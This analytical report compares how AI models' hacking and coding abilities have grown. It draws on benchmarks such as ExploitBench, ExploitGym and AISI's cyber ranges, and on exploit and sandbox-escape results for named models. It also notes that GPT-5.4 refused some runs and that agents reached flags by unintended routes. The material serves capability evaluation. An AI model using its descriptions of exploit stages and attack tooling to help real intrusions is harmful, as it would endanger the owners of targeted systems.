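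The best models' scores on the Cyber-ECI have followed a roughly straight line since early 2025. In April 2026, Mythos Preview reached a score that the trend would have reached in about November, which put it about 7 months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5), so the two intervals overlap. An early version of Mythos Preview, which some outsiders tested, scored very close to GPT-5.5. Much of the final version's gain comes from tests of building exploits and from AISI's simulated networks, so the index is better evidence about those skills than about finding flaws.

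A model's lead over the trend is more informative than a high score, because it corresponds to the leftovers in the invented example. If Carlini and colleagues are right that Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvements, the model should also be well ahead of the trend in coding. Epoch AI publishes a software engineering index, but its study compares Mythos Preview only with the hacking trend.

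### How fast each skill grows

If hacking depends heavily on coding, the length of tasks that models can complete (their time horizon) should grow at similar rates for both skills. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that, as of February 2026, the best models' time horizon for hacking had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Using METR's data, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks over roughly the same period.

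A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a slower rate for hacking. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus used METR's method with help from ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, or 9.8 months measured from 2019.

| Measure | Tasks | Token limit per task | Success rate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
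|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI hacking horizon | Self-contained tasks in finding and exploiting weaknesses | 2.5 million | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR software horizon, as AISI reads it | Software engineering | AISI gives none | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| Lyptus hacking horizon | 291 security tasks | 2 million | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

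The last column is calculated from the doubling times, and small differences between them compound quickly. Over two years, a skill that doubles every 4.2 months grows about 52-fold, while one that doubles every 5.7 months grows about 18-fold. If Lyptus's rate for hacking and AISI's rate for software were both right, models' coding skill would be growing much faster than their hacking skill. If both of AISI's rates were right, the two skills would be growing at nearly the same pace.

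The data can't settle whether hacking and software skills are improving at different rates. When AISI left out one model at a time, its estimated doubling time for hacking ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which includes the 4.2 months for software. Three months earlier, in November 2025, AISI had put the hacking figure at 8 months. It has timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relies on experts' guesses for the rest. AISI's reading of METR's results also covers a slightly different selection of models.

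The token limit matters even more. A token is a chunk of text, often a short word, and the limit caps how much a model can read and write during a task. Lyptus gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex 2 million tokens per task and got a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours. With 10 million, the same model's horizon was 10.5 hours. At Lyptus's doubling time, that increase equals about ten months of progress. AISI keeps its limit low so that results stay comparable over the years, and says that this understates what models can do. Comparing the hacking and software figures is fair only if token limits hold back both skills equally, and nobody has shown that they do.

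Time horizons are even harder to compare than their growth rates. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five sets of security tasks and found that horizons doubled about every five months, compared with METR's figure of about seven months for software at the time. The hacking horizons were much shorter than METR's for software, which suggests that models lag at hacking, but Peters agreed with a reader that his estimates of how long the tasks take people could explain a significant part of the gap. If a task that takes an expert an hour is recorded as taking ten minutes, solving it adds too little to a model's measured horizon.

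The tests also can't reliably measure the most capable models. The longest task in AISI's set takes a person about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. AISI says that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat its earlier trend by a wide margin, but it cannot tell whether they are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. For software tasks, METR excludes models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours when it fits trends, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows the same rule in its projections.

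AISI added Mythos Preview to METR's series as a check, and the software doubling time shortened from 4.2 months to 4. A model exactly on the old trend line would have left the figure unchanged, so Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend in software too, as Carlini and colleagues' account predicts. But the change is small, and it depends on a time horizon near the limit of what METR can measure. AISI's later results don't include a new doubling time. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two of OpenAI's newer models broke into a simulated network with no planted flaw, which is only a count of successes.

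If hacking and software horizons do grow at the same rate, they are two rising lines like those in the invented example. Either a shared ability or a general increase in computing power and training data would produce them. Similar rates do rule out the possibility that hacking stands still while coding improves, which was reasonable to believe a few years ago.

### Models trained for one kind of work

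Models trained especially for coding come closer to an experiment than the trends do. If coding practice carries over, these models should be good at security for their size and age. *TOSSS* (Damie, Makhanu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including two that their makers sell specifically for coding. Each model saw 1,000 pairs of functions from real software, half in C or C++ and half in Java. One function in each pair contained a publicly recorded vulnerability, and the other was the same function after the developers had fixed it. The model only had to choose between them by answering A or B. In one pair, the only difference was a check that a reference is not NULL, much like one of the two changes that OpenBSD's developers made.

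When the question didn't mention security, the best models scored between 0.86 and 0.88 on the C and C++ pairs, where guessing would score 0.5. The two coding models, Qwen3 Coder Next and Codestral 2508, scored 0.644 and 0.680, and both finished in the bottom four for both languages. When the researchers asked directly for the more secure version, most models improved a little, but Codestral chose the vulnerable function in 36 more of the 500 C and C++ pairs than before. Damie and colleagues suggest that training for code generation may favour code that works and reads well over code that is secure.

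This is decent evidence that a model sold for coding isn't necessarily good at security, but weaker evidence about coding skill, because the researchers didn't test the models on coding and a product label is a poor measure of it. The top-scoring models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are also ones that programmers use every day. Release date and size probably explain much of the ranking, as they do in Epoch AI's data. The three Claude models tested scored 0.752, 0.808 and 0.864, in order from the oldest to the newest and largest.

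Codestral scored 0.680 on C and C++, against 0.480 for Mistral Large 2512, a bigger model from the same company that isn't specialised for coding. This suggests that coding practice helps, but the lead shrinks to 0.608 against 0.548 when the question mentions security, and it disappears in Java. Choosing the safer of two functions is also very different from hacking. A model could recognise every missing check without knowing how to use one to take over a machine, and a model that is good at hacking could prefer the shorter function when the question doesn't mention security.

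In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) argue more directly for treating coding and security as separate skills, and say companies should train models specifically for security work, as they have for coding. In one of their tests, models had to say whether single functions in C, Java and Python were vulnerable, and how. The researchers' own defence model, a version of an open model with 80 billion parameters, had the highest overall F1, a score that combines the share of flaws a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. It scored 0.873, against 0.833 for OpenAI's coding model Codex 5.3.

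The difference is partly in how readily each model reports a flaw. The paper's rates imply that the test had 78 vulnerable functions and 72 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 72 of the vulnerable functions and raised 31 false alarms. The specialised model caught 66 and raised only 7. The researchers trained it to call a function harmless when in doubt, which may be better for a security team with limited time. But these results show that it is more careful about reporting flaws, which does not make it better at finding them.

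Their other test used five web applications with 118 known flaws, and the models had no access to the source code. General-purpose models found 4–8% of the flaws when the researchers just told them to look for vulnerabilities, and 10–19% when they also had professional testing tools. These poor results from models that write good software suggest that coding skill helps less when there is no code to read. The researchers then gave models a detailed procedure for each type of flaw. For example, to test whether one user can see another's data, an agent logs in as different users and compares the responses. The detection rate for each type of flaw rose above 50%, although this is not quite the same measure as the share of all 118 flaws.

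The procedure also worked when the researchers ran the same agents on general models, Claude and Gemini. That weakens their case for specialised models and suggests that the general models lacked a method more than ability, like the developers in the earlier study who found a flaw once somebody told them to look. GPT-5.4 refused to continue in two or three runs out of five, so some of the low scores reflect refusals rather than inability. The rankings also call for caution because Dahiya and colleagues built the models that they rank best.

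Lyptus's results, by contrast, suggest that coding models can be good at hacking. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes them as 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, both above the trend. GPT-5.3 Codex, one of OpenAI's coding models, was thus about as good at hacking as a leading general model from the same period. The weak security results for coding models in *TOSSS* may therefore be due more to the models being small or cheap than to coding practice. However, a coding model that hacks well may also have had security training, so we can't tell from its name alone where the skill came from.

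None of these studies compares coding and hacking scores among models of equal general capability. Damie and colleagues include different kinds of models but no coding scores. AISI has both horizons but follows only the best models of each period, so skill and release date advance together. Epoch AI's indexes for general capability, software engineering and hacking provide most of the data needed to check whether, among models with similar general scores, the better coders are also the better hackers. The main difficulty would be finding enough models, because few have taken a wide range of hacking tests, and those that have are mostly the newest and largest.

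## Which parts of an attack keep pace with coding skill, and which lag?

An AI's abilities to find a flaw, exploit it and move through a network may improve at different speeds, which a single hacking score can hide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview, released that April, are useful for checking this because testers have tried both on all three parts of an attack. Opus 4.6 was already strong at programming, so it should have been good at any part that follows directly from coding skill.

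### Finding flaws

Opus 4.6 could find flaws, including the 112 in Firefox that Carlini and colleagues reported, but it is hard to establish how much better Mythos Preview is. Epoch AI knows of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which scores still have room to rise, so it looked at what happened when companies used Mythos Preview on their own software. Anthropic gave selected companies access to it through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar models.

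Epoch AI's count of publicly recorded flaws rated high or critical at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) in under three weeks.

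However, Palo Alto Networks was describing OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's, and the companies were searching far harder than usual. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for running the model. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, so the full $100 million would pay for at least 5,000 searches of that size. Epoch AI thinks earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much running them.

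The experience of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, supports this. Its code is among the most heavily audited in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners over it before Project Glasswing. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI infers that those tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could have found. Curl may also have had so few flaws left that, as with a saturated benchmark, even a much better searcher would have found almost nothing.

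AISLE tested small open models on code it had already picked out, so its results, which Epoch AI also cites, don't settle whether earlier models could have found these flaws.

A better comparison would give older and newer models the same targets. XBOW, a company that sells automated attack testing, did roughly this, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. Its lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was smaller. XBOW's chart shows about 11 finds per miss for Mythos Preview and 7.5 for GPT-5.5, or roughly 92% and 88% of the flaws. XBOW also said that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produces equal or better results for less money.

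Mythos Preview has a clearer advantage in distinguishing real flaws from false alarms. Cloudflare and the maintainers of curl both remarked on how few false alarms it raised. Four of its five reports on curl were false alarms, which is a small number for a program that size. Epoch AI thinks this is partly because the model is so good at writing exploits, since a working attack proves that the flaw exists. Skill at exploitation therefore makes discovery less work, because people spend less time checking reports.

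XBOW thought Mythos Preview was even better at reading code than at writing it. Yet losing access to the running program hurt its performance more than losing the source code, even when the flaw was entirely in the code. So skill at reading code does not replace repeatedly testing guesses on the running program.

### Turning flaws into exploits

Opus 4.6 was much worse at the next step, turning known flaws into working exploits. Carlini and colleagues had it try several hundred times on flaws in Mozilla's Firefox 147 browser, and it succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The gap is far too wide to be due to chance, even if the two models made somewhat different numbers of attempts.

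Academic researchers have since built harder tests than Anthropic's own experiment. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets before it fails. For each of 41 flaws in V8, the model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool.

The model can earn credit for 16 capabilities, which Lee and Brumley arrange in five levels:

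1. It reaches the faulty code.
2. It makes the vulnerable version behave differently from the repaired one, for example by crashing it.
3. It gains some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, the walled-off area where a web page's data is stored.
4. It reads or changes memory outside the sandbox.
5. It controls what the program runs, up to arbitrary code execution.

A program grades each attempt, so a model can't pass by claiming success. To test whether an exploit can read memory, for example, the program puts a secret random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it. V8's usual defences stay on during the tests.

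Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models. These reached the faulty code on nearly every task and often caused a crash, but only GPT-5.5 got outside the sandbox, on just one flaw. It achieved arbitrary code execution on that flaw only when it ran in OpenAI's own coding agent. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws. Cheng and colleagues, who ran the Claude models for this benchmark, report a total of 21 after adding a test variant in which the software prompted models to continue if they stopped early.

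*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers much more software, with 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. Within two hours, it must run code it has no permission to run and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Another AI model then reads the record of the attempt to check that the exploit used the assigned flaw and not an easier one.

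The researchers first tested the models with the standard defences off, then repeated each model's successful tasks with the defences on. In this table, the number of successes without defences appears before each arrow, and the number with them appears after it.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
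| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 |

Defences hurt the weaker models much more. With defences on, Mythos Preview kept 29% of the successes it had with them off, GPT-5.5 kept 18%, GPT-5.4 kept 6% and Opus 4.6 kept none. Scores with the defences off therefore understate how far the weaker models would trail the best against real software.

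The size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 also depends on the scoring. If any route to the hidden string counts, Mythos Preview has 226 successes and GPT-5.5 has 210. In many of the successes added by this looser scoring, the agent was studying the assigned flaw when it noticed a more useful one nearby. In a few, it decided that the assigned flaw was a dead end and searched for another. An exploit test can therefore also measure how well a model finds flaws, although Wang and colleagues caution that a model may already know about flaws in old software.

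Cheng and colleagues say that every model had the same prompt, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview's trials. These two facts could explain some of the gap between 120 and 157, but neither could plausibly explain the gap between 15 and 157.

### Why exploitation came late and then fast

Exploits have many steps, and a small improvement at each step can make a huge difference to the whole. Suppose an exploit has eight steps and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the whole exploit works is

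P(success) = *p*⁸

If an exploit takes eight steps, a model that gets each step right half the time succeeds in about 0.4% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 43%. Reliability at each step less than doubles, but the success rate rises more than a hundredfold. Someone who counted only finished exploits would therefore see almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump.

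Persistence has a similar effect. Suppose the weaker model can detect a failed step and try each step up to three times. Its chance of getting through a step rises from 50% to 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and its chance of completing all eight rises from 0.4% to 34%, although it is no better at any single attempt. ExploitGym allows such retries because the agent can reset the target after a crash. A good coding agent also retries when a test fails.

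Wang and colleagues found some evidence that persistence matters. When they gave two of the models six hours per task, Opus 4.6 made nearly all its progress in the first half hour and levelled off at about 15 successes. Mythos Preview kept succeeding well after two hours and showed no clear plateau.

But persistence alone does not explain the leap. In the ExploitBench variant that prompted models to continue, only Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution. Lee and Brumley also found that the public models could get useful control from flaws in which V8 mistakes one type of data for another while running WebAssembly (a low-level language for web pages). They got none from flaws in V8's compiler, which require the attacker to work out how several stages of optimisation interact. Mythos Preview succeeded with both classes. The difference seems to be one of understanding, which more attempts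 would probably not have made up for.

The leap also looks steeper when one compares only Anthropic's models. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 had 15 successes, GPT-5.4 had 54 and GPT-5.5 had 120. ExploitBench, which gives partial credit, also shows gradual improvement. All the models that Cheng and colleagues tested could reach or trigger the flaws, those since Opus 4.6 made some progress inside the sandbox, and Mythos Preview was the first to escape it reliably. Exploitation lagged behind discovery, but models were improving at it before they could complete an exploit.

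### Moving through a network

The gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is smaller in network operation. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both on "The Last Ones", its 32-step cyber range. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5, which finished in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

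"The Last Ones" has about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in, and the experts who built the range planted a chain of weaknesses for it to follow. Success depends heavily on how long the model keeps working. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in computing power took a model roughly the same distance further, and the researchers saw no plateau.

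This makes it hard to say what a range measures. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the leading models on short security tasks and nearly seven months behind on the ranges, though AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. If the problem is following long plans, models should get better at operating in networks as they get better at long software projects, which fail for the same reason.

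RAND, a research institute, gave novices and technically skilled people a set of capture-the-flag tasks, with eight hours to work and the best chatbots of August 2025 to help them. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and hardly anyone solved the harder tasks. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same tasks to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each task in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when processes froze.

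In this comparison, the people had chatbots that could only give advice, while the later models were newer and could also run commands themselves. The study therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from each change. Capture-the-flag tasks also don't test network operation as a whole, because the target doesn't react. Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests need defenders who can notice an attack and respond to it.

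In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results on a harder range, with stronger security and no planted route. The range represents a company that does sensitive research, and the model has to gain administrator control of the research section. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Sol could nearly complete "The Last Ones", an undefended range, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Doing well there was therefore a poor guide to how a model would cope with a better protected range.

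The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, much as an engineer does when investigating an unfamiliar system. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges.

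Zero Energy still leaves out much of what makes real networks hard to attack. It had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team to respond to alerts. One of Windows' main security features was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. AISI had meant the models to break into the network's outer machines first, but a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal systems directly, though still without passwords. The developers' safeguards against misuse were also off. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the range's security design. Its Peter Haigh wrote in a post about the test that the results are no evidence that a model "could evade a capable security operations team", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He added that many real company networks may be less secure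 than Zero Energy.

AISI has one result from a system in real use, its own cloud platform. A frontier model used less than £150 of tokens to find a chain of five steps that would let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. AISI's engineers could follow the chain once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The weakness was in the platform's setup, so finding it required understanding how the parts fitted together more than reading any one program.

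Staying unnoticed remains the least tested skill. To do it, an intruder has to judge what each command will set off before running it. XBOW's results suggest that this kind of judgement may lag behind coding skill. XBOW rated Mythos Preview excellent or good at detecting flaws but only mediocre at deciding whether commands were safe, and summed up the model's answers as "Technically right, practically wrong". The test concerned safety rather than stealth, so it is only weak evidence about staying unnoticed.

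### Does a hacking agent need hacking tools?

If hacking took expertise that coding agents lack, software built specially for hacking should do much better than those agents. Researchers have built such software around language models, with several cooperating agents, plans for searching through possible attacks, and large collections of security tools. Wang and colleagues instead ran their models in ordinary coding agents, with no special tools for exploitation. Mythos Preview used Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 used Codex, OpenAI's equivalent.

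*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) compares Codex, a general coding agent, with specialised hacking systems on 104 small web applications made by XBOW, each with a hidden flag. With GPT-5, Codex solved 70 of them (67.3%) in each of two rounds, while MAPTA, which divides the work among three roles, had a published score of 76.9% with the same model. With GPT-5.2, Codex averaged 79.8%, while PentestGPT V2, which has 38 tools and a method for choosing between attacks, had a published score of 85%.

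The specialised systems were ahead by 9.6 and 5.2 points. Changing the model made a bigger difference. Without any security additions, Codex scored 92.3% with GPT-5.5, 25 points higher than with GPT-5. On tasks where one user can access another's data, as in the shop with the numbered invoices, Codex's success rate rose from 70% to 100%.

Codex also did worse, and cost more to run, with a detailed security prompt. It solved 64 and 58 tasks in the two rounds, compared with 70 in each round with its default prompt.

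The study has several limitations. Dhakal and colleagues took the specialised systems' scores from published papers rather than running the systems themselves. The tasks are public, so models may have read about them, although the researchers changed the flags. GPT-5.5 had a larger budget than GPT-5, but it still solved 89 tasks within GPT-5's limit. Every agent also ran on Kali Linux, which comes with a large collection of security tools. The study therefore shows that a coding agent can do without a specialised hacking system, but it didn't test whether one can do without hacking tools.

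Giving an agent more tools may not help much either. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), CyberStrike scored 55 with 30 tools and 58 with 115, a difference small enough to be chance. Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues built several hacking agents of increasing complexity and tested them on 30 web tasks (*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, 2026). Claude Code solved 19, about as many as the purpose-built agents, and all of them struggled with the same kinds of task. This suggests the remaining difficulties lie in the models.

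Written advice has produced mixed results. Chacko (2026), in *When Skills Don't Help*, reanalysed 180 runs of a capture-the-flag agent given between 591 and 36,001 tokens of documentation. Results with the least and the most documentation differed by 8.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But Dahiya and colleagues' detailed procedures did help their models, perhaps because the tasks were different. In a capture-the-flag task, the agent needs to find only one way in, and one is known to exist. Dahiya and colleagues wanted their models to find as many flaws as possible, and a checklist is more useful for a thorough search than for a single break-in.

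The basic loop of acting and checking the result makes much more difference. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reports that in earlier benchmarks, such a loop consistently raised models' scores substantially in every category of task. Coding agents already have this loop because programmers need it.

In *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar, who works for ProjectDiscovery, a company that makes security-testing tools, had Anthropic's models up to Opus 4.8 and four open models attack a set of websites without source code or hints. He then read the logs of 54 failures by hand. The model failed to find the flaw in only one of them. In 46, it had already attacked the right flaw but couldn't complete the attack.

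Many of the mistakes he describes would be familiar to any programmer. One model worked out the entire attack, then failed because it hadn't encoded an ampersand in a web form. Another read the right server name in a file, then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong server. These models knew enough about security but lacked the careful execution that also makes a coding agent useful. If these cases are typical, practice at ordinary software work should turn some of these failures into successes.

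Koyalwar's targets were small and each was meant to contain a flaw, so finding one was far easier than in a program like curl. Successful runs were also not always successful hacks, since half of the solves departed from the route the task's designer intended, and models got the flag from six targets without any exploitation. He also could not establish how often models failed because they lacked the ability and how often they had it but didn't use it on that run. His two measures of this differed by a factor of about five.

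## Does hacking skill appear in a model that was not trained to hack?

If practice at ordinary software work can turn failed attacks into successful ones, a model should get better at hacking even without hacking exercises in its training. The most direct test is to train a model without such exercises and then measure how well it hacks. Anthropic says it did this twice in 2026, with Claude Opus 4.8 and its successor, Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 was a far better hacker than Opus 4.8, though not as good as Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had built when Opus 5 came out.

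"Not trained to hack" here refers only to the second of the two stages in which companies train a model. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text, including a great deal that hackers and security researchers have written about their work. In the second, post-training, it practises tasks, often by reinforcement learning. Anthropic says it never deliberately had Opus 5 practise attacks, but the model has almost certainly read about thousands of them.

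### Two explanations for Mythos Preview

The argument began with Mythos Preview, which showed a sudden jump in hacking skill. Besides their Firefox experiment, Carlini and colleagues regularly ran Anthropic's models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, places where a tester can feed in data. They graded the worst crash a model could cause from 1 to 5, where 5 means full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and its smaller relative Sonnet 4.6 each reached 3 only once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached 5 on ten fully patched programs.

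Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general improvements rather than security training. Sceptics reply that a large jump in one skill usually comes from training aimed at that skill. Mythos Preview gained most in security, a good deal in software engineering and less in most other areas. We would expect roughly this pattern if Anthropic had improved its coding exercises and added security exercises for the first time. Anthropic could have adapted the hacking tests it already ran for safety reasons, because a test that scores attacks automatically can also be used to reward them in training. This is guesswork, but the pattern of gains does need explaining.

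If hacking skill comes from general improvement, a model trained without security exercises should still become a better hacker as it becomes a better programmer. Two models that program equally well should also hack about equally well, even if only one has practised attacks. If the skill comes mainly from security exercises, a model without them should stay a poor hacker while its coding improves, and a fairly ordinary model that gets them should become much better at hacking. Both explanations could be partly right, if coding skill gets a model started and security exercises make it reliable.

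Testers had two versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI describes the early one as an internal checkpoint, meaning a copy saved during development, and says the later one was much better at security. If both came from the same pretraining, they were the same size and had been trained on the same text up to that point, so the improvement came from post-training. That would count against the idea that the skill came simply from building a bigger model. It wouldn't show that Anthropic added security exercises, because models also practice coding during post-training, and that could have caused the improvement.

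### Two models without security exercises

When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, it said in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it had "intentionally avoided" training the model on security tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the testing report released with the model, attributes the model's security skill to general improvements. It also gives results for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on the same tests.

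Mythos 5 is harder to compare on coding because Anthropic published coding scores mostly for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is the same model with extra safeguards, which send risky-looking requests to Opus 4.8. The first two rows below therefore use Fable 5 in the last column. All the security results come from tests with the safeguards off.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (fixing real software) | 69.2% | 79.2% | 80% (as Fable 5) |
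| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 59.0% | 68.8% | 69.7% (as Fable 5) |
| ProgramBench (rebuilding a program from its behaviour) | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model caused a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where it gained full control | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Firefox: attempts that gave a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
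| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

OSS-Fuzz here is Anthropic's own test, named after the Google project that supplied its targets. The model gets an up-to-date program and an entry point, with no hint about where a flaw might be. CyScenarioBench comes from Irregular and simulates a whole operation, including staff and a monitoring system that responds. (The system card for Mythos 5 gives Opus 4.8 a crash on 61.5% of the OSS-Fuzz targets. That seems to be a slip, because Anthropic had earlier reported 61.5% as the share on which Opus 4.8 scored nothing.)

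These results count against the strong version of the sceptics' view, that a model can't come close to Mythos Preview's skill at exploits without practising attacks. If Anthropic is right about its own training, neither Opus model practised attacks, yet the newer one, Opus 5, found crashes at twice the older one's rate and completed 99 exploits on ExploitBench, up from 2. Opus 5 also scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on that test, with an average of 10.14 of the 16 capabilities against 9.90. Three months earlier, sceptics had taken Mythos Preview's skill at exploits as a sign that Anthropic must have trained it to attack. However, Anthropic gave Opus 5 up to twelve hours per attempt, where the benchmark's makers allow five, and Mythos Preview kept its lead in Firefox, where it produced a working exploit in 70.8% of attempts.

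It is much less certain that *coding* skill made the difference. Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8 at nearly everything. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 and Opus 5 scored 30.2. Opus 5 is also better at using a computer's screen and mouse, at office work and at science. Anthropic claimed only that hacking improved along with general capability, and a comparison between two models that differ in so many ways can't show more than that.

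According to Anthropic, Opus 5 is much better at checking its own work and trying again until it succeeds, which would help with both software engineering and hacking. In one test, it had to rebuild a machine part from a drawing it could not view directly, so it wrote software to extract the shapes from the image file. When an engineer at a trading firm asked it to connect to a new exchange's price data, it found no live data to check against and built its own test system. Exploit development needs the same habits, because an attacker has to build tools for measuring a target that nobody has documented. ExploitBench gives a little support to this, since prompting Opus 5 to keep going when it stopped early raised its average only from 9.62 to 10.14, so it was already persisting without being told.

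### Why hacking improved more than coding

Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 10 percentage points, and the success rate in Firefox rose by almost 44. Percentage points are a poor way to compare the two, because the tests started from such different levels. Odds, the number of successes for each failure, are fairer:

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

The odds of success rose 1.7-fold on SWE-bench Pro, from 2.25 to 3.81, and 11-fold in Firefox, from 0.096 to 1.10. Even measured by odds, hacking improved much more than coding, in a model that was reportedly given no hacking exercises in training.

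Exploits have many steps, which may be enough to explain the difference. If a Firefox exploit took eight independent steps, Opus 4.8's success rate of 8.8% would mean it got each step right about 74% of the time, and Opus 5's 52.4% would mean about 92%. An improvement of that size in general care and reliability might add only 10 points to a test of shorter tasks. The number of steps is an assumption, and real steps are not independent, but general improvement can produce a steep rise on a long task without any special cause.

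Another possible explanation is that Opus 5 recalled published material. Its knowledge runs to May 2026. By then, Mozilla had fixed the Firefox flaws, Carlini and colleagues had published detailed accounts of how Mythos Preview built its exploits, and the 41 flaws in ExploitBench had public fixes. Opus 5 could therefore have read about some of the same flaws, or about techniques that had worked on similar ones. Recall is much less likely to help on CyScenarioBench, because Irregular wrote every scenario from scratch and keeps them private. On that test, Opus 5's odds of success were only 1.6 times those of Opus 4.8, almost exactly the improvement on SWE-bench Pro.

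The slower improvement on CyScenarioBench could reflect the kind of skill it measures, which is planning and recovering from mistakes in a long operation rather than building a difficult exploit. Anthropic also used only nine of its challenges. The result therefore doesn't establish that hacking and coding improve in step, or that public material inflates the other results.

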